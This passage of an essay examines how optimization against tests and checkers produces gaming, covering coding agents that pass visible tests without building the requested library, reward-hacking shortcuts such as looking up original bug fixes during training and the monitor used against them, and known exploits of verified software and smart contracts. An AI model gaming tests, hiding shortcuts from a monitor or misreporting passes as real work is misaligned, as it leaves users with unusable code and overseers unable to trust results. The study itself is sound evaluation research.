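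More search didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the 90th percentile often rose in later steps. An earlier study by the same group found a clearer trend in agents speeding up GPU code. The visible score was the speed of a piece of code in isolation, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. The share of tasks with a visible speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. For a graded target, this fits the prediction that the gap grows with pressure.

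Showing the agents tests that combine features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help an agent that could have built the combinations but had no reason to, and to help much less if the agent can't build them.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too strong. They found on inspection that deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was a program whose features worked separately but couldn't share information. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't recognise columns that came from a join.

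Ordinary mistakes can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program then passes 95% of single-feature tests but only 0.95^4, or 81%, of tests that need four features. This 14-point gap appears without any adaptation to the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, which suggests that the gaps came more from limited ability than from exploiting the tests.

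A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision also had a gap of 14.5 points on SpecBench, even though its developers never optimized it against the visible tests. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The developers had relied on a suite of more than 900 valid programs, and adding more valid programs would not have revealed the fault.

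Whether something counts as gaming depends on what the author would reject, so a database that can't combine features counts against the visible suite whatever the cause. But the gap alone doesn't show how much of the failure was caused by optimization. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) note in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that ImpossibleBench gives clearer evidence, because its tests contradict the written task and any pass must exploit the evaluation. Another approach is to compare what the same agents build with and without access to the tests.

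### The same task with and without tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) made that comparison in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to recreate an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework, and scored the result with 222 browser tests. In six runs, the agents had no access to these tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code. Six of those twelve runs included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal.

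Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access to them, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In the other run, the agent never ran the suite and passed 161.

The browser tests needed a demonstration page to run on, and some agents put the working code there instead of in the library. Ma and colleagues inspected four parts of each library, including sorting and column resizing. In seven of the twelve runs with access, at least one part was missing from the library or present but unused. One run passed 221 tests with a single 1,758-line file and no library. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in two runs that had passed all 29 resizing tests. One run still passed all 29 because the page had its own copy of the code, while the other failed 12.

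Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library passes every test and the agents couldn't read the test code. It is still gaming in the sense used here, because whoever asked for a reusable library would reject a page that nobody can reuse. The specification had a gap, since the tests checked how the table behaved but not where its code was.

The control group greatly strengthens the case that the tests caused the failure. In the runs without access to the tests, all four parts of every library were in use. Qualities that the suite didn't measure also declined with access, even when they took little effort to keep. All three Claude runs without access included the agent's own unit tests and a file for publishing the library, and none of the six with access included either. The warning may have helped Claude, which kept its library intact in all three runs with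 the warning and in one of the three without it. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both runs where it had the warning and used the tests. The experiment covered only two agents and one task, so it shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

### Rewarding passes in training

Those agents had access to the tests only while working on a task, not during training. *The Verification Horizon* describes training in which the Qwen Team used passing the tests as the reward. Each task came from a bug fix on GitHub and had a script that failed on the buggy code and passed on the repaired code. In an unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix.

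The team then added a monitor that checked the agent's commands, network use and edits for suspicious patterns, and lowered the reward when it found a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent read recent runs and added new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The last row is the sum of the two kinds of pass.

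| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passes that didn't ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. However, a pass counts as "clean" if the monitor finds nothing, and the same monitor supplied the penalty, so a model that had learned shortcuts missing from the list would also look clean. The regular reviews reduce this risk, but an independent audit of the clean passes would be better evidence. The 20-point rise may also overstate the model's gain in skill, since it may have started to solve honestly some tasks that the other model solved by looking up the answer.

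### What repeated scoring does to a hidden test set

Hiding the test code is not enough if the agent still sees the results. One agent in Ma and colleagues' experiment ran the suite 114 times. Two papers from 2015 explain how quickly a hidden test set can become unreliable when its scores are returned.

Suppose a contest has n hidden yes/no labels, and contestants submit k sets of answers and learn the accuracy of each. If they fix all k sets in advance, chance moves each score by around 1/√n, and the largest error among them is of order √(log k / n). If each set can depend on earlier scores, the error can reach order √(k/n). For n = 10,000 and k = 400:

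- fixed in advance: √(log 400 / 10,000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points
- adapted to earlier scores: √(400 / 10,000) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points

Both expressions leave out constant factors, so their growth matters more than their exact values. Going from 400 submissions to 1,600 raises the first by about 11% and doubles the second.

*The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, shows how this happens with an attack in which the attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 10,000 hidden labels, each kept set beats chance by about 0.4 percentage points on average. After 400 submissions, a vote among the 200 or so kept sets combines these small advantages and scores about 54.5%, while the best single random set would typically score about 51.5%. On new labels, the vote is right half the time, because the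 attacker has learned nothing about the problem.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, got a similar result in a setting closer to normal data analysis. They generated data whose labels were pure noise and used a holdout set of 10,000 examples to help choose variables. A classifier with 500 variables then appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the same holdout set.

Both papers protect the test set by releasing less information. Dwork and colleagues' method returns the training score unless the holdout score differs too much from it, in which case it returns the holdout score with added noise. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. The error in the best score is then of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), or about 0.11 in the example, which is still large but hardly grows with further submissions.

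These results assume that the test items are a random sample, which the tests in a coding suite usually aren't. They also describe worst cases, and few programmers would combine random guesses. But coding agents often get much more than one number back. One run of Ma and colleagues' suite returned 222 separate, named verdicts. Agents can use this feedback to make real repairs, as many did there, but once a test's results reach the optimizer, the test is no longer held out and can't measure the result independently, even if its code stays secret.

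### Tests that reject correct work

A suite can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects that it had released in 2024. A model receives a bug report and the code, and its change must pass tests that came with the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functionality that the bug report didn't mention.

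The audit covered tasks that models often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is still more than the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

One task was based on a bug report requesting that a diagram tool show Python type hints. The tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. A model can pass such a test by guessing the name or by remembering it. Another task depended on an unstated parameter, `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of tasks or their original fixes. When a test rejects most correct solutions, selecting for passes favours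 models that have seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, its checks for leaks and the hidden requirements that its tests assume.

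Agents can fail tests because of requirements that the task description leaves out. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 98 graded tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found that 25 had a test that relied on a name or file path an agent could not infer from the description. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Removing the affected tests shifted scores within projects but left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. Across four other benchmarks, the problem affected at least a third of tasks where the descriptions were release notes or model-written summaries, and almost disappeared where the developers had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

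## Do invariants resist gaming better than examples?

A lookup table that passes a fixed list of tests will fail an invariant once the checker tries new inputs. But an invariant such as "the output is in order" can accept a program that a single example would reject, such as one that always returns an empty list.

Programmers usually check invariants with property-based testing, which the Haskell tool QuickCheck introduced in 2000 and the library Hypothesis made popular in Python. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, divide such a test into a generator, which draws the inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether the program's output is acceptable. The target is a statement about all valid inputs:

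for every valid input x, P(x, f(x)) holds

Here f(x) is the program's output and P is the property. The test tries only a sample of inputs, 100 by default in Hypothesis. When one fails, the library shrinks it to a simpler input that still fails. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses repeated numbers. Its output is always in order, but it fails on any list with a duplicate if the property also requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

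The oracle needs no stored answers, so testing a new input takes little more than running the program. If the generator draws ten numbers between 0 and 99, there are 10^20 possible lists, and a table of a million lists has one chance in 10^14 of containing the next one. Fresh inputs also help catch faulty programs that passed earlier tests by chance. In the earlier example, where about five of 100 faulty programs passed 300 random tests, another 300 tests would cut the expected number to about 0.24. Both advantages disappear if the checker reuses the same random seed, because the inputs are then a fixed list of examples.

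Property tests can still miss faults that their generated inputs rarely trigger. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a run of 100 random inputs misses the fault 99% of the time. For their benchmark, Jing and colleagues put 365 such faults into 40 Python libraries. They chose faults that generic random inputs would almost never trigger and that the libraries' own tests would not catch. Language models then had to write property tests from the documentation. A fault counted as found only if a test failed with it and passed without it. When told to use Hypothesis, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the faults.

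### Properties that wrong programs satisfy

A standard property for a file compressor is the round trip:

decompress(compress(x)) = x

One invariant for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This rules out any loss of data, and nobody has to work out what the compressed file should look like. But the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, satisfies the invariant when used for both compression and decompression, even though it compresses nothing.

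Requiring a compressor's output to differ from its input excludes the identity function, but a program that flips every bit still passes. Requiring every output to be shorter than its input excludes both programs, but no lossless compressor can meet that requirement. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would share a compressed form, and decompression could not recover both.

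A size requirement therefore has to specify what data it applies to, such as "news articles in English must shrink by at least half in total". This excludes the identity function and the bit flipper. But if the articles are a fixed set, the compressor can return an article's number and the decompressor can hold copies of them all. Testing on fresh articles prevents this, but the compressor could still save each file to disk and return a short key for the decompressor to look up. This passes both requirements on every file unless the checker runs the compressor and decompressor on separate machines. The requirements also leave speed, memory use and performance on photographs unspecified.

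Decompressing a compressed file should return the original for every file, but compression makes only some files smaller. An author who needs to specify the size reduction has to go back to sampling, with its weaknesses.

Metamorphic relations raise a similar problem. They compare a program's outputs on related inputs, which helps when nobody knows the right output for either. On a map without one-way streets, for example, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the route from B to A. A route planner that always answers zero satisfies this relation. Naziri and colleagues used such relations to test the software that serves language models, where a prompt has no single correct response. Some relations required responses to stay the same, for example when other requests shared the batch. An engine that always gave the same reply would pass those but fail the relations that required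 a difference, such as when the engine applied fine-tuned weights.

A test can also be gamed through the inputs it discards. One of the tests in that study compared two functions of the PostgreSQL database and skipped any query the server rejected. The test found a real bug, but a server could pass it by rejecting the queries it would otherwise get wrong.

Researchers can look for these loopholes before an optimizer finds them. In *Beyond Superficial Tests*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one agent write incorrect programs that satisfied a proposed property, so that their system could strengthen the property. This raised the mutation score, which measures how many deliberately planted faults the tests catch, by 9.79% over the baselines. Developers confirmed 45 previously unknown bugs that the system found in widely used libraries. The method can find only the loopholes its agent generates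 programs to exploit, but unlike ordinary bug-hunting, it tests the specification itself.

### Properties as checks on model-written code

Property tests catch errors in model-written code that example tests miss. In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues had language models write property tests for two benchmarks of short Python tasks, MBPP+ and HumanEval. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs that passed the unit tests failed a property test. Of the MBPP+ programs that also passed a hidden test suite, 3.6% to 7.4% failed a property test. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a model-written property can be wrong. But in a manual audit, 26% of the failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions.

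False alarms are a bigger problem on complex software. Naziri and colleagues compared two tools that use language models to write property tests, running them on ten programs, including databases, compilers and PyTorch. They sampled 30 distinct failures from each tool when it used Claude Opus 5. Only 9 of the failures from Agentic-PBT were real bugs, and only 4 from the other tool. The samples are small, so Agentic-PBT's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 17% to 48%. Many of the false alarms came from expectations that the documentation didn't support.

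The tests were still useful for finding bugs. The researchers filed 136 reports of bugs that nobody else had reported. Maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3, and the rest were awaiting a response. One confirmed type of failure was in the job scheduler cronie. According to its manual, a step can follow an asterisk, so `*/2` in the day-of-week field should mean Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but the program that lists upcoming jobs also included midnight on Monday. A test that checked only for crashes would have missed this.

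When a test raises a false alarm, a person can ignore it, but a training run would penalise the correct program. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram, Lemieux and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 could write correct tests for 21% of the properties in library documentation, and writing properties has become much easier since then. Even so, the false-alarm rates above seem far too high to use such tests as a reward without filtering them first.

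Known examples can help filter out incorrect properties. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one agent to write programs and another to write properties, and discarded any property that contradicted the public tests. In a pilot with 34 hard programming problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B was much better at checking programs than at writing them. It wrote correct programs for 32.4% of the problems but verified programs correctly in 76.5% of cases, or 88.2% with filtering.

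The same paper tested properties as feedback. A model received a program that had failed a test, along with either the expected and actual outputs or the rule that the program had broken. On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the success rate was 28.1% without feedback, 32.0% with the outputs and 36.2% with the rule. The rule may have helped more partly because it gives the model less to copy than an expected output does. But He and colleagues measured only one attempt at repair, and none of these studies used properties as the reward in a long training run, so they don't show whether properties survive heavy optimization.

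### What a silent fuzzing campaign shows

Fuzzing applies far more pressure. A fuzzer may run a program billions of times, looking for an input that violates an invariant, often just "the program doesn't crash". Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and make small changes to them, so the search builds on earlier progress.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied how fuzzing results grow with computing power, using almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in about half the time. But finding a constant number of additional bugs in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. The same pattern appears in a simple model where each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before. Each bug then takes about twice as many inputs to find as the previous one, so a bug ten places later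 takes about a thousand times as many.

Long stretches without a new bug are therefore normal even when bugs remain. *STADS* (2018) uses a method from ecology, treating each program behaviour as a species and estimating the probability that the next input will discover a new one. Since a new bug would be a new species, this probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals one. The simplest estimate is 1/m, where m is the number of inputs since the last discovery.

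After a billion inputs with no discovery, the estimate is one in a billion. If a bug does occur at that rate, a campaign of a billion inputs misses it 37% of the time, and an attacker who runs ten billion inputs finds it with a probability of 99.995%. The estimate can also be too low, because a fuzzer that learns from its progress may become more likely to reach a bug over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators which ignore this can mislead an engineer into stopping orders of magnitude too early.

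More importantly, the estimate covers only what that fuzzer can reach. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an Android app that fails only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't generate battery events will never find the fault. Google (2024) found real cases after using AI to write new fuzz targets, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. One exposed a bug that was probably two decades old and that the existing targets could not have reached. Another found a bug in a function that a human-written target already covered.

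In 2026, AI models found such bugs by reading code. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, that let an attacker run code on a machine while it started up over a network. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Google's AI found the same flaw independently. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let a local user gain extra privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

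These cases don't refute the cost law, which describes what happens when the same fuzzer runs for longer. A model that reads the right function may easily find a bug that random changes reach once in a trillion tries. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Between April and September 2026, the AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37. Each system found bugs that the other missed. The overlap was 25%, but that method tends to understate it, and dedicated experiments put it at about 60%.

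A developer using a parser or simulator as a checker in training should therefore be careful about relying on a clean fuzzing record. A similar fuzzer would probably find few new bugs, but a language model trained against the checker may search for ways to pass more like BigSleep than like a fuzzer.

### Attackers who are paid to break invariants

Attackers have a strong incentive to break the invariants of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A contract can check an invariant during every transaction and cancel the transaction if the check fails. This avoids the problem of sampling, because the check runs on every input that occurs. Attackers must find a harmful transaction that the invariant allows, or an error in the check.

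In April 2018, an attacker exploited such an error in the BeautyChain token. The contract let a user send the same amount to several people, after checking that the user had enough tokens to cover the total. This rule was sensible, but the contract computed the total wrongly. The attacker entered two recipients and an amount of 2^255. The total, 2^256, was too large for the contract's arithmetic and wrapped round to zero, so the check passed. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about $900 million.

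Audits don't reliably catch these errors. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $100 million from Balancer, a trading protocol that several security firms had audited. Its pools priced their shares using a quantity, called the invariant, that ordinary swaps should not reduce, but rounding errors reduced it slightly. The attacker ran many swaps with balances so small that these errors became large, then profited from the depressed share price.

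Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts*, asked how many past attacks simple invariants would have stopped. They collected 27 attacks from 2020 to 2022 that caused over $2 billion in total losses. Their tool, Trace2Inv, filled in 23 general templates, such as an upper limit on withdrawals, using the first 70% of each contract's transaction history. They used the remaining 30% to measure how often the resulting guards would have blocked legitimate users. They also judged by hand whether an attacker who knew about a guard could still have made a similar profit. "Gas" in the table is the unit Ethereum uses to measure and charge for computation.

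| Guard | Attacks blocked, of 27 | Blocked attacks that could get round it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on gas supplied to a call | 18 | 17 | 2.4% |
| Limit on gas used by a call | 15 | 0 | 2.6% |
| No calls from other contracts | 15 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Best combination for blocking attacks | 23 | 3 | 3.99% |
| Best combination with under 1% false alarms | 20 | 2 | 0.28% |

The guard that blocked the most attacks was almost useless against an informed attacker, who could just supply less gas. The limit on gas used blocked fewer attacks but was much harder to evade, because the attacks needed the computation. Many attacks also needed another contract to carry out a long series of steps in one transaction, often with a loan that had to be repaid before the transaction ended. An invariant is much harder to game when it restricts something the attack needs. However, Chen and colleagues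 chose the best combinations using the same 27 attacks, so those combinations would probably do somewhat worse against new attacks.

Bobadilla and colleagues wrote invariants by hand for individual contracts, using the attack reports and allowing up to eight hours for each case. They succeeded for 28 attacks and failed for 25. All 28 invariants blocked the attacks they were written for, but this was a condition for including them. The researchers replayed the original attacks without trying variations. For AlkemiEarn, which lost $89,000 in March 2026, the invariant stops users from liquidating their own accounts. An attacker who knew about it could at least try to liquidate the account from a second one.

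The invariants also left 98.3% of 108,637 earlier transactions unchanged. But 93% of those transactions came from two contracts whose invariants interfered with almost nothing. Across the other contracts, about 80% were unchanged. Some of the blocked transactions were earlier attacks or misuse. But for Yearn, a fund that invests users' deposits, the invariant blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, all from a bot doing routine work, because it allowed only the fund's governance to call a function that the bot also needed.

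Finding the right invariants without knowing the attack was much harder. Bobadilla and colleagues ran three automatic invariant generators on the 28 contracts. The tools produced candidates for most of them, but found only 2 of the 28 invariants that would have stopped the thefts.

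## What happens when formally verified programs are attacked?

A smart contract can check an invariant on each transaction as it arrives, whereas formal verification covers every input before the program runs. Developers state a property in logic and prove that the program has it, and a proof checker verifies each step of the proof.

The file compression library lean-zip is a recent example of a formally verified program. Ten AI agents wrote it in the programming language Lean and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, for every file under 1 gigabyte and every compression level.

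The proof doesn't rely on sampled inputs, so an attacker can't look for one that the tests missed. But the round-trip property still doesn't require files to get any smaller, and the theorem covers only the functions it names, as Lean's logic models them. The running program also depends on a compiler, a runtime library and a processor. These belong to the trusted base, meaning the software, hardware and assumptions that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. An attacker can look for a false assumption, or for some harm that the proved property doesn't rule out.

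### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved its C code correct, and for some processors they extended the proof to the compiled binary, so nobody there has to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
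- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Hardware management.** The code that manages caches and address translation is correct and doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour.
- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent starting state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally. The proof checker doesn't force this list to be complete.
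- **Direct memory access.** Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- **Side channels.** The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing.

The proof also requires that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. The developers think the other assumptions are much more likely to cause problems.

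Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years. It counted 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 before code verification began in earnest, and verification found the other 144. The early testing may have been light, so these numbers may overstate the advantage of proof over a serious testing campaign.

### Code next to the proof

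Compilers provided one of the largest tests of verified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody knows what a random program should output, so the researchers compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined and 52 that it leaves unspecified.

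Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. These included CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith, their testing tool, found six bugs that produced wrong code in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not cover. It found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, where compilers optimize the code, though it found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers.

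Distributed systems show a similar split. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across servers. They read the code, disturbed the network and file system during tests, and checked for bugs known from other systems. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in verification tools, and two were in specifications. They searched specifically for protocol errors for more than eight months and found none.

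Many of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when the read returned only part of one. It also deleted its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between those steps lost data. The buggy components were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

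kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the lean-zip library by an AI agent, Claude, in April 2026. The author withheld the library's theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory faults in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

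One bug was in the archive parser, which no theorem covered. A ZIP file records how much compressed data it contains, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a recorded data size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every program written in Lean. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size for its own bookkeeping. If a file specifies a size of 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more data into that space. An attacker could reach this bug through the unverified parser.

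### An attack that the model left out

Some proofs concern a protocol's design instead of its code. WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi traffic, starts with a handshake of four messages in which a device and an access point derive a shared key. As Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) note in *Release the Kraken*, researchers had proved both the handshake and the encryption secure. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens nevertheless broke WPA2 with an attack called KRACK:

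1. The attacker sits between the device and the access point and passes on the first three messages. The device installs the key, replies with the fourth message and starts to send encrypted packets, which it numbers in order.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts the packet numbers.

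The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream that depends only on the key and the packet number. Two packets p₁ and p₂ with the same number therefore use the same keystream k. If ⊕ stands for combining two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), the encrypted packets satisfy

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

In the KRACK attack on WPA2 Wi-Fi, an attacker makes a device reinstall a key it is already using. This resets the packet number, so the device can encrypt two different packets with the same key and number. An attacker who can guess the contents of one can then read the other without learning the key. The handshake still keeps the key secret, and the encryption is still sound if no packet number repeats, but the proofs of these properties didn't cover a device installing the same key twice.

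The standards body IEEE adopted a countermeasure, but Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed it in 2018 using messages from a power-saving mode. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks, which included the power-saving mode and let the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. They proved that certain countermeasures are sufficient in this model. Their proof is much stronger evidence than the earlier ones, which they call "proof sketches", but they knew what to add to the model partly because someone had already broken the protocol.

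### Proofs that nobody ran

Verified cryptographic libraries are a harder test because their developers can claim that proofs cover nearly all of the difficult code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) reports on HACL*, a library that he helped develop and that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of generated C and assembly, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unverified C. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company, Cryspen.

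Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which uses another name for the company, disputes this. It reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. One concerns a step that multiplies y by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. Correct rounding requires adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder, but the specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down. For d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 1,664/2 = 832 instead of 0. Another error was a lemma stating that all numbers of up to 12 bits fit in a single bit.

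The program computed the right values, so a completed proof that it matched the incorrect specification should have failed. But under the default build settings, the checker accepted the affected modules without checking their proofs. The project's status page still listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software and Bhargavan at Cryspen, so neither is a neutral source on how serious these errors are. But the rounding error is easy to confirm by hand, and it shows that "verified" on a status page is weaker evidence than a proof someone can rerun.

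When AI agents write both the code and the proofs, the verified code can still be wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that coding agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with built-in support for proof. The prover accepted every proof, but the software still contained defects. In FrodoKEM, a key-exchange method, one routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

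Formal verification also finds ordinary bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verifying a Rust version of the hash function SHA-3 uncovered a routine that could overwrite bytes it had just produced. The bug appeared only when a program requested output in several pieces. The library's own team found it independently by comparing implementations.

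### Looking for counterexamples in proved code

Nearly all of these failures lie in neighbouring code, the trusted base, the specification or a proof that the checker skipped. To some extent this has to be true, because no input can violate the proved property if the checker is sound, the model is accurate and the proof is complete. The studies can still show how often those conditions fail, and whether verified code can go wrong in ways that its users care about.

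A formally verified program can still fail in ways its proof does not cover. In Verdi, one function collects the log entries that a server has missed. Its developers verified it in the proof assistant Coq, which then translated it into OCaml. When a server had missed more than 500,000 entries, the translated function called itself until it ran out of the memory set aside for such calls, and the leading server crashed. The proof did not limit how much of that memory the function could use, so the stated property still held, but a user would reasonably say that verified code crashed.

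CompCert had a similar problem in the code it generated for PowerPC processors, which store certain offsets in 16 bits, so they can't be lower than −32,768. CompCert's model of the processor didn't include this limit, so the compiler produced an offset of −44,432. The assembler rejected it, as CompCert's developers had expected. If the assembler had silently truncated the number instead, the resulting program would have been broken even though the compiler was correct according to its model.

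A specification can also allow faults that the program doesn't have. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server stopped filtering out duplicate requests, and the changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness doesn't include this filtering and that they knew the specification left it out. Whether or not the omission is a bug, an optimizer rewarded for passing verification could have removed the filtering without losing reward.

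The FrodoKEM routine is the clearest case in which proved code gave wrong answers, and the error was in its specification. None of these studies found an input that made a program, as modelled, violate a property that a checker had fully verified. However, Fonseca and colleagues found two faults in IronFleet's verification tools that could let incorrect programs pass.

### What a clean record is worth

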